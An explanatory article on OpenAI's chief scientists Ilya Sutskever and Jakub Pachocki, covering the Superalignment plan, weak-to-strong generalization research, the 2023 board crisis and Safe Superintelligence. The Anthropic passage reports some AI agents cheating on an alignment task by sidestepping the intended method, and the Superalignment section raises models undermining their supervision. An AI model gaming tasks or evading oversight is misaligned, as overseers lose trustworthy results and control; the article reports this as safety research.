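# OpenAI's chief scientists: Ilya Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki

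## Sutskever's research leadership and the Superalignment team, 2015–2024

OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It has had two chief scientists. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, left in May 2024, and Jakub Pachocki succeeded him. The chief scientist decides which ideas the company pursues and which problems its researchers take up first, but shares control of the computing budget with other executives. How that budget was divided mattered a great deal in Sutskever's last year.

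OpenAI's stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people across most fields. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and value, including in situations its training did not cover.

These systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, developers score the model's outputs and train it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scaling means improving models by training them with more computing power ("compute") and data.

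### From AlexNet to OpenAI

Sutskever earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2012 he, Hinton and a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, entered a network now known as AlexNet in a contest for recognising objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The type of network was old, but the three had made theirs much larger than usual and used graphics processors to train it on 1.2 million labelled pictures. Two years later, at Google, Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le applied a similar approach to translation. Their "sequence-to-sequence" method used no hand-written grammar. One network converts a sentence into a list of numbers, and a second generates the translation from that list.

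The idea for OpenAI came up when Sutskever had dinner with Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman at a California restaurant (University of Toronto, *This U of T alum is leading AI research*). Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). OpenAI (2015) introduced him as research director in its founding announcement. He was chief scientist by March 2019, when the company listed him under that title among its board members.

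### The bet on predicting text

A language model takes in some text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Training compares those probabilities with the piece that actually follows, then adjusts the model to make that piece more likely. Nobody has to label anything, so almost any text can serve as training data.

In a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in March 2023, Sutskever explained why he thought training a model to predict the next word could produce more than fluent imitation. He gave the example of a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the culprit. To predict the next word well, he suggested, a model has to have followed the plot. More generally, he thought that predicting text very well requires some grasp of whatever produced it. His argument doesn't establish how good the prediction has to be, or whether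 simpler statistical tricks would stop being enough before that point.

In April 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running internal state, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable, and the researchers could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing that unit's value. This was early evidence that a network could learn to recognise sentiment without being given any labels for it, although product reviews are an easy place to find such a unit because they are mostly opinion.

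Two months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, a design that processes a whole passage in parallel and so makes better use of large computers. OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The first, in 2018, had 117 million parameters; GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The basic design changed little between versions, but each model was larger and trained on more text.

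Sutskever co-authored the 2017 work and all three GPT papers, but was never the first author. Radford led most of them, and Sutskever's name appears last or nearly last, where this field tends to put the senior researcher. He did not co-author the 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that gave the bet a quantitative basis. It found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts held-out text, falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute increase. He also did not co-author the 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT. His role in those two papers was as head of the laboratory's research.

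### Openness, control and consciousness

In the founding announcement, Brockman and Sutskever promised that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk and the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the meantime he favoured sharing everything, partly because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI released the email in March 2024, during its legal dispute with Musk. Sutskever had already argued against openness in public in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without details of its size or training data. He told The Verge that the company's early openness had been a mistake and that open-sourcing very powerful AI was a bad idea.

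In 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit subsidiary to pay for the research. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that they considered giving Musk a majority interest and the right to fill four of twelve board seats, with one seat each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk told the jury in 2026 that he had meant his majority to shrink quickly, but Sutskever did not trust that at the time. In an email of 20 September 2017, written for himself and Brockman, he told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to create a structure that allowed one. In the same email he asked Altman, whom he would vote to remove as chief executive six years later, why he wanted that job so much and whether AGI was truly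 his main motive.

Sutskever's best-known public remark is a tweet from 9 February 2022: "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". He offered no definition of consciousness and no evidence. Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, answered "Nope" and added that consciousness would need a kind of architecture that no current network had. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London replied that in the same sense a large field of wheat may be slightly pasta. Altman defended Sutskever's curiosity and contrasted it with LeCun's certainty. Neither side stated a test that could have settled the question.

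In an interview that MIT Technology Review published in October 2023, Sutskever said his priority had shifted from the next GPT model to figuring out how to keep a future superintelligence from going rogue.

### The Superalignment plan

In July 2023, Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, formally took on the problem of controlling superintelligence. Their *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that they would lead together. They wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human disempowerment or extinction, and that no one had a way to control it.

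They worried mainly about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to align a chatbot. People compare the model's answers, and the training reinforces the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but it gives no reliable signal when the model writes, say, a million lines of code that no human reviewer can follow.

Sutskever and Leike did not propose to align a superintelligence directly. They wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of compute, and have it do most of the remaining work. Before anyone could rely on such a system, OpenAI would have to align the system itself:

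- For training, other AI systems would help people to evaluate work that is too hard for people alone, and the team would study how a model's behaviour carries over to tasks that nobody can check.
- For validation, automated tools would search for bad behaviour and for warning signs in the network's internals.
- As a stress test, the team would train some models to be misaligned on purpose and see whether its methods caught them.

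The Superalignment team aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years, and success would include convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that the problems were solved.

Leike's earlier team had already listed training AI systems to do alignment research among its three lines of work, and most of that team moved into the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The new elements were the deadline, the resources and the involvement of the chief scientist, who made this work his main research focus.

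The introduction to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarizes the plan as building a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher, then using it to solve the rest. Much depends on that researcher being trustworthy. The plan makes sense if there is a stage at which AI is good enough to do alignment research but still weak enough for people to check. If the first system able to do the work can also mislead the people checking it, the plan assumes what it is meant to achieve. Sutskever and Leike acknowledged in a footnote that their assumptions might fail, including the assumption that models could not detect and undermine their supervision during training.

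OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The 20% was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had 100 units then and 400 some years later, the promised 20 units would be 5% of the later total. The promise did not include a schedule. Leike wrote on Twitter that 20% was not a small amount, AIwire reported.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

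The team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), appeared in December 2023 and examined one part of the plan, how supervision carries over to tasks beyond the supervisor's ability. Since there was no superhuman model to test, a small model stood in for the human and a large model for the superintelligence. Sutskever and Leike are the only two of the twelve authors not marked as primary authors. Pachocki appears in the acknowledgements for technical advice.

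The procedure has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct answers; fine-tuning is further training on a particular task. Its accuracy is the weak score. Then have it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes and all.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those flawed labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, the best one could hope for.

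The measure of success is the share of the gap that the large model makes up:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small model gets 60% of questions right and the large model gets 90% when trained on correct answers, a gap of 30 points. If the large model reaches 75% when trained only on the small model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or 0.5 of the gap. If it copies the small model perfectly, errors included, it scores 60% and recovers nothing.

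Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that a large model can outperform the small model that labels its training data because pretraining has already equipped it for the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. The small model's mistakes also follow a pattern, but the large model learns it less easily. With unlimited labels it would learn the mistakes as well, and the advantage would disappear. The experiments showed the start of this. When the two models were far apart in size, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data.

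On 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewards the large model for confidence in its own answers. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that later repeated the experiment, describes this term as a kind of averaging. If the small model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the large model gives it 0.9, the method rounds the large model's answer up to 1 and, with equal weights, trains the model towards 0.65. That target still favours "yes", whereas training on the small model's answer alone would have pulled the large model over to "no". With the added term, the recovered share rose to nearly 80%. According to *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the summary OpenAI released with the paper, the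 resulting model performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The other two tests went less well. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors were almost useless, and for a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Using a series of gradually larger models, each labelling data for the next, helped on chess but did little on the other tests. The third test was reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Students recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Additional pretraining-style training on the same conversations raised the recovered share by 10 to 20 percentage points. This was the weakest result in the paper and arguably the most relevant, since developers use reward models to align chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone would probably scale poorly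 to superhuman models. They called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also gives two reasons why its experiment might overstate how well the method would work on future models. Those models will be very good at predicting what people say, so they may find human errors easier to copy than GPT-4 found the errors of a small model. GPT-4 had also probably seen many of the test tasks in some form during pretraining, in text by competent humans, whereas no one will have written down superhuman answers for a future model to learn from. The researchers partly tested the second concern with images. They used AlexNet, which Sutskever had helped build in 2012, to supervise a network that had learned from unlabeled pictures, and that network still did much better than AlexNet.

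Later work has confirmed the basic effect and found limits to it. EleutherAI used two openly available models, one about sixteen times the size of the other, and found a positive result on all 21 datasets where one was possible. The confidence term beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21, which was not enough to rule out chance, although the original paper had also found little benefit at that scale. The group also pointed out that verifying whether a model has generalized well requires a better source of truth than the weak supervisor.

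Changes in the data do more damage. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which used artificially degraded photographs, the student did worse than its teacher for 11 of 19 kinds of degradation. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when teacher and student are closer in size, which is discouraging for a problem defined by a very wide gap. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the quality of the teacher and to training too long on its labels. The three steps and the formula have become a standard setup, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses unchanged.

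Anthropic, a competitor, has come closest so far to building the automated alignment researcher of the 2023 plan, and its system worked on this same problem. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days on the best known methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method also worked on mathematics (94%) and less well on programming (47%), but it made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a full-size commercial model. Some of the agents cheated, and the researchers disqualified those entries. One agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the student pick that answer without consulting the teacher. The researchers had also chosen a problem with a single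 number to maximise, which most alignment problems lack. In a later study, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy.

### The end of the team

Sutskever led the Superalignment team in practice for less than five months. According to sources cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), he did not return to work after the November 2023 vote against Altman and had no part in directing the team from then on. He announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week.

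On 17 May Leike explained his resignation on X. He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities, and that the disagreement had reached a breaking point. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote, as quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He added that his team had at times struggled to get compute and that its work was becoming harder to do.

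OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into its planned four years. Kahn writes that about 25 members remained and that they learned of the decision after Leike had resigned. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the team's work more closely with its other research and had begun doing so "weeks ago". Gizmodo (2024) reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models.

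Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn, citing six people familiar with the team's work, reported that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. Its share of the ordinary quarterly budget was much smaller, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the team lost its only member with enough standing to argue for its share. One said the problem had existed from the start.

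All six spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and Kahn had no compute figures from OpenAI to compare with their account. The pledge was also vague. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. On that last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in the spring of 2024, however many requests it had turned down, though the question became moot when it closed the team.

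OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Brockman had already replied to Leike on X. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, and called for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn read this as a shift in emphasis from methods for much stronger future models to testing the models under development. At the end of May the company announced a new safety committee, which Altman would help lead. In *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, Morris (2024) presented it as a replacement for the team that Altman had dismantled.

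Leike moved to Anthropic that month to continue the same research. By late August, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, a former researcher told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). Those who left included Schulman, who had taken over the work in May, and Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu, who were among the weak-to-strong paper's primary authors.

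## The firing and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and three other directors voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. The vote took Sutskever away from the Superalignment team. Four days later the board agreed to take Altman back, and Sutskever lost his board seat.

The first accounts of that week relied heavily on unnamed sources. Better evidence came from a lawsuit Musk filed against OpenAI in February 2024, accusing the company and its leaders of abandoning the non-profit mission he had funded. Lawyers in the case, Musk v. Altman, questioned Sutskever under oath twice, in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025 and before the jury on 11 May 2026. The deposition took place about two years after the events, and he often answered that he did not remember.

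### Four votes out of six

By 2023 OpenAI had a large business, but the board of its non-profit parent, a charity called OpenAI, Inc., controlled all of it, including the for-profit arm set up in 2019 to raise capital. The directors did not answer to shareholders. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars but, as Confino (2023) explained, could not tell OpenAI what to do.

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were founders who worked at the company. The other three held no shares in it: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security. Under bylaws from January 2016, a majority of directors could add or remove members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. A majority was four,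 so if Altman and Brockman both opposed a change, the three outside directors needed Sutskever's vote to make it.

This balance arose during 2023, when three other directors left and the remaining six could not agree on replacements. Toner wanted another expert on AI safety. She said in her deposition that Altman had mostly proposed people from commercial start-ups and had contributed significantly to the deadlock (quoted in Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*).

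According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but he objected to the word "planning" because removing him had not been feasible before. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures from the board created one.

### The 52-page memo

Sutskever once considered both Altman and Brockman friends, and he officiated at Brockman's wedding in 2019. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (The New Yorker, 2026) reported that in the autumn of 2023 he spent weeks in secret discussions with the three outside directors about whether the two men were fit to run the company. Toner told the court that the process started when Sutskever came to her with his concerns.

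He then wrote a 52-page memo, which became an exhibit in the lawsuit. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He testified that the outside directors had asked for the memo. He said D'Angelo had most likely made the request, by asking something like whether he had screenshots. He had already told the three directors what he thought of Altman, and he believed the right response was to fire him.

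Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a longer effort to gather evidence than the deposition supports. According to the deposition, Sutskever thought about removing Altman for a year or more but collected the evidence only once the directors wanted it.

Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman. When he was deposed, his lawyers had a copy of it but had not given it to Musk's side.

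Most or all of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, with whom Sutskever had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, went through the memo with Sutskever and asked what he had checked. He had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Murati was also his source for a claim about how Brockman had left an earlier employer, which he did not check with Brockman.

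Another section concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that November. Sutskever accused Altman of misreporting to Murati whether Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought the model needed a safety review. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He told Eddy he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it. When she asked why he hadn't talked to the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." In the memo he had suggested that the directors speak to some of them, including Bob McGrew, but he did not know whether anyone had.

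The memo may still have been accurate. Murati had worked directly with Altman, and in 2026 she testified by video that he "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever said he had since learned no facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Still, four directors dismissed Altman partly because of a memo that drew mostly on one colleague's material, which Sutskever had not checked against anyone else's account.

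### 17 to 21 November

OpenAI (2023) announced on Friday that the board had fired Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no example. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay in his job. He resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), citing The Information, reported that Jakub Pachocki, then director of research, had also quit, along with two other researchers, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Mądry. According to press accounts, Sutskever denied at a staff meeting that the board had carried out a hostile takeover and said it had done its duty to the non-profit's mission.

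That weekend, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and letting Anthropic's leaders run the combined company. Sutskever, whose sworn account is the most detailed available, placed the discussions on Saturday, or possibly Sunday. He said Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call, but he did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. On a second call, Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who lead Anthropic, sounded excited but raised practical obstacles. The idea was dropped very soon after it was raised. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

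A merger had some basis in OpenAI's stated principles. When it announced its for-profit arm, OpenAI had repeated a promise from its charter to merge with a "value-aligned organization" if this avoided a race that crowded out safety.

Sutskever also described a meeting after the firing at which the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would go against the company's mission. He recalled Toner replying, even more bluntly than this, that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that point his own answer was "definitely 'No'".

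On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate. Murati was by then pushing for their return, according to the newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

On Monday, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow them. Employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and the signatures eventually reached 745 of about 770 staff (97%). Sutskever also signed, even though he was on the board himself. He said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

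On Tuesday, the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Larry Summers. *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, which contains messages to staff from Altman and Taylor, confirmed the new line-up. Altman wrote that he felt "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and was discussing with him how Sutskever could continue his work at the company. He also thanked Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry for coming back. Pachocki had left only days earlier, and would become chief scientist six months later.

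### Sutskever's reversal

Sutskever gave the same reason for changing sides both times he testified. In 2025 he said he had withdrawn his support for the firing because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. In 2026, according to Calcalist, he told the jury, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." Observer reported that he called his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt. He also testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about the firing.

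Sutskever's regret was therefore about the consequences, and he did not withdraw the accusations. At the trial he confirmed the memo's central charge. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes him as saying that an environment in which executives lack correct information is not "conducive to reach any grand goal". He blamed the board for rushing, being inexperienced and following legal advice that "wasn't very good".

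Money may also have been a reason for Sutskever's reversal. Messages that emerged in the lawsuit indicate that he held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares in November 2023. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether he had worried about losing his equity that weekend, and he said no. There is no way to check his answer, because saving the company would also have saved his shares.

Sutskever told the jury that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, and in the deposition he said OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Musk's lawyers asked to treat him as a hostile witness because of the stake, but the judge refused and instead gave both sides extra freedom in questioning him. His financial interest is a reason to be cautious about testimony that helped OpenAI, such as his statement that the founders had agreed that they needed a for-profit company. It gave him no obvious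 motive to tell a jury that Altman had a habit of lying, so that testimony is somewhat more credible, although he also had a reason to justify his own vote to fire Altman.

### Why the board acted

The directors attributed the firing to Altman's lack of candour. Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern relating to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

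Her deposition contains examples. In April 2023 Altman wrote to the board that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest and should step down, because a Quora product used AI models from several companies. Toner objected that the directors had just agreed on a standard for such conflicts and that D'Angelo met it. She said that Altman then promised to talk to D'Angelo about the difficulties his role was causing inside the company, but that she later found out Altman had never tried to solve the problem. The board also discovered that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up fund. He had not disclosed this, even though he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in the company.

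McCauley, in her own deposition, answered yes when a lawyer put six factors to her:

- Altman was slow to help add an AI safety expert to the board.
- He said that the safety board, a joint body with Microsoft that reviewed new models, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 when it had not approved them all.
- He did not tell the directors about a GPT-4 test in India that had gone ahead without that review.
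- He did not tell them about ChatGPT before its release.
- He claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety board review.

Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, also testified about ChatGPT, saying that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of notice (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The GPT-4 Turbo item has weaker support. McCauley said the directors had seen screenshots, and the screenshots on this subject in Sutskever's memo all came from Murati.

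Many observers at the time suspected that a dispute about AI safety had led to the firing. The Economist called the board's reasons "murky" but thought they might involve new products and too little concern for safety. Other press reports cited alarm over a research advance named Q*. The main evidence against this explanation comes from WilmerHale, the law firm that the new board hired in December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary of its findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

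Yet four of McCauley's six factors involve safety oversight. The two accounts are compatible if the directors did not think any particular product was dangerous but had stopped believing what Altman told them about safety checks. Such distrust would matter a good deal to a board that was responsible for ensuring that AGI benefits humanity and depended on the chief executive for most of its information.

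A struggle for control of the board also played a part. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing her. The essayist Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted that week, argued that Altman wanted to use the article as a pretext to remove Toner, which would have given him a majority to appoint friendly directors. Altman would have needed Sutskever for that majority, since the two of them and Brockman would have been three of the remaining five directors. To remove Toner, those three needed one more vote, either D'Angelo's or McCauley's. If Altman did misreport McCauley's opinion of Toner, as she testified, he misreported the opinion of a director whose vote could have decided the removal.

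Press reports also suggested a personal grievance. According to these reports, Altman reduced Sutskever's role and promoted Pachocki in October 2023, and Sutskever complained to the board. The sworn evidence confirms friction between the three men, though there is less of it about a promotion. In a section of the memo about "Jakub", Sutskever accused Altman of lying and of pitting Pachocki against him. He testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run." He had experienced this himself, unlike much of what the memo describes. The grievance may have affected when he acted and how strongly he felt, but it cannot have been the original cause if, as he testified, he had already been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

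Altman disputes the central charge. According to ABC7 News, he told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings". WilmerHale's public summary contains no finding on whether he had lied to the directors. The firm concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion, but also that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the report itself, and includes Taylor's statement that the old board had acted in good faith. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. Sutskever said he had no reason to question either man's independence.

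People disagree much less about the board's handling of the firing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called it "amateur city" and testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had supposedly been less than candid about. Nadella was not neutral, as he acknowledged that he and colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors for the new board and vetoed at least two. But Sutskever and WilmerHale made similar criticisms of the process.

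On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on the merits of his claims, and the judge agreed, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The trial also revealed a change in the rule that had allowed the board to fire Altman. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) describes an analysis by an expert witness for Musk, which found that since October 2025 dismissing the chief executive has required two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors, instead of a simple majority of the non-profit board.

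## Sutskever's departure, Safe Superintelligence and later views on AI progress

Sutskever remained an OpenAI employee for almost six months after Altman's return, although according to Kahn he no longer came to work. His name still appeared on company publications, including the weak-to-strong paper in December 2023 and OpenAI's public reply to Musk's lawsuit in March 2024. That month Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he hoped to work with Sutskever for the rest of his career, but would not discuss Sutskever's plans.

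Sutskever announced his departure on X on 14 May 2024. He called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that the company would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman, Brockman, Murati and its new research leader, Pachocki. He was leaving for a project he called "very personally meaningful".

Sutskever's praise when he left is hard to reconcile with the memo he had written seven months earlier, whose central charge he repeated in court in 2026. Leike, who resigned the same week, openly criticised OpenAI. Days later, Vox reported that the company had been making departing staff promise not to criticise it or risk losing their vested shares. Altman then said he would end the practice. Sutskever's shares were worth billions, so his praise is weak evidence of what he thought.

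### One goal and one product

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) on 19 June 2024. His co-founders were Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. Fortune (2024) described it as a commercial enterprise with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. On its website, SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It planned to release no chatbot or other product before then, so it would have no revenue in the meantime. Sutskever told Bloomberg that he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", the industry's term for policing harmful content.

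The argument for the plan is that when companies sell AI, competition pushes them to take staff and computing power away from work that doesn't help them keep up with rivals' releases. Sutskever had seen something like this with the Superalignment team, whose requests for processors OpenAI's managers routinely refused. A company with no products wouldn't have to put launches ahead of other work. SSI promises to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and says its business model insulates both from short-term commercial pressure.

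SSI's plan does not remove the pressure to build superintelligence first. If a competitor seems close, SSI has the same reason to hurry as any other AI company. It also depends on investors for all its money. OpenAI began with stronger protection from commercial pressure, as a non-profit, and still set up a for-profit arm within four years.

### Investors, Meta and Nvidia

SSI raised its first $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Gross, then chief executive, said a product was probably a few years away. The Verge noted in *OpenAI cofounder raises $1 billion for his OpenAI rival* that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backed SSI, had opposed California's AI safety bill. SSI raised another $2 billion in the spring of 2025. By then investors valued it at $32 billion, though it had no product.

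Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. Gross left SSI at the end of June, after which Sutskever became chief executive and Levy president. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview published on 25 November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether Gross would have left a company that was making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that he had turned Meta down, but that Gross "in some sense said yes" and gained "a lot of near-term liquidity" by moving there. He added that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta.

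On 27 July 2026 SSI announced a partnership with Nvidia. In the joint press release, NVIDIA (2026) said that access to its new Vera Rubin systems would raise SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. It also said it had made a "substantial" investment in SSI, but did not give the amount. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of multiple billions of dollars for the investment, and data from PitchBook, which tracks private companies, that put SSI's total funding at more than $7 billion. That total excludes the Nvidia deal, according to the Chinese outlet 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026). Eight months earlier, Sutskever had told Patel the total was $3 billion, and SSI has announced no funding round that would explain the difference.

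Nvidia said it had invested after getting rare access to SSI's research. The investment is the closest thing to an outside opinion on that research, but Nvidia also sells the hardware SSI will use.

Early that August Gavin Baker of Atreides Management, an SSI investor, said on a podcast that the company would release its first model within the month. Later that month Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just gotten access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name the model, but 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) inferred that it was SSI's, partly because Andreessen Horowitz has invested in SSI.

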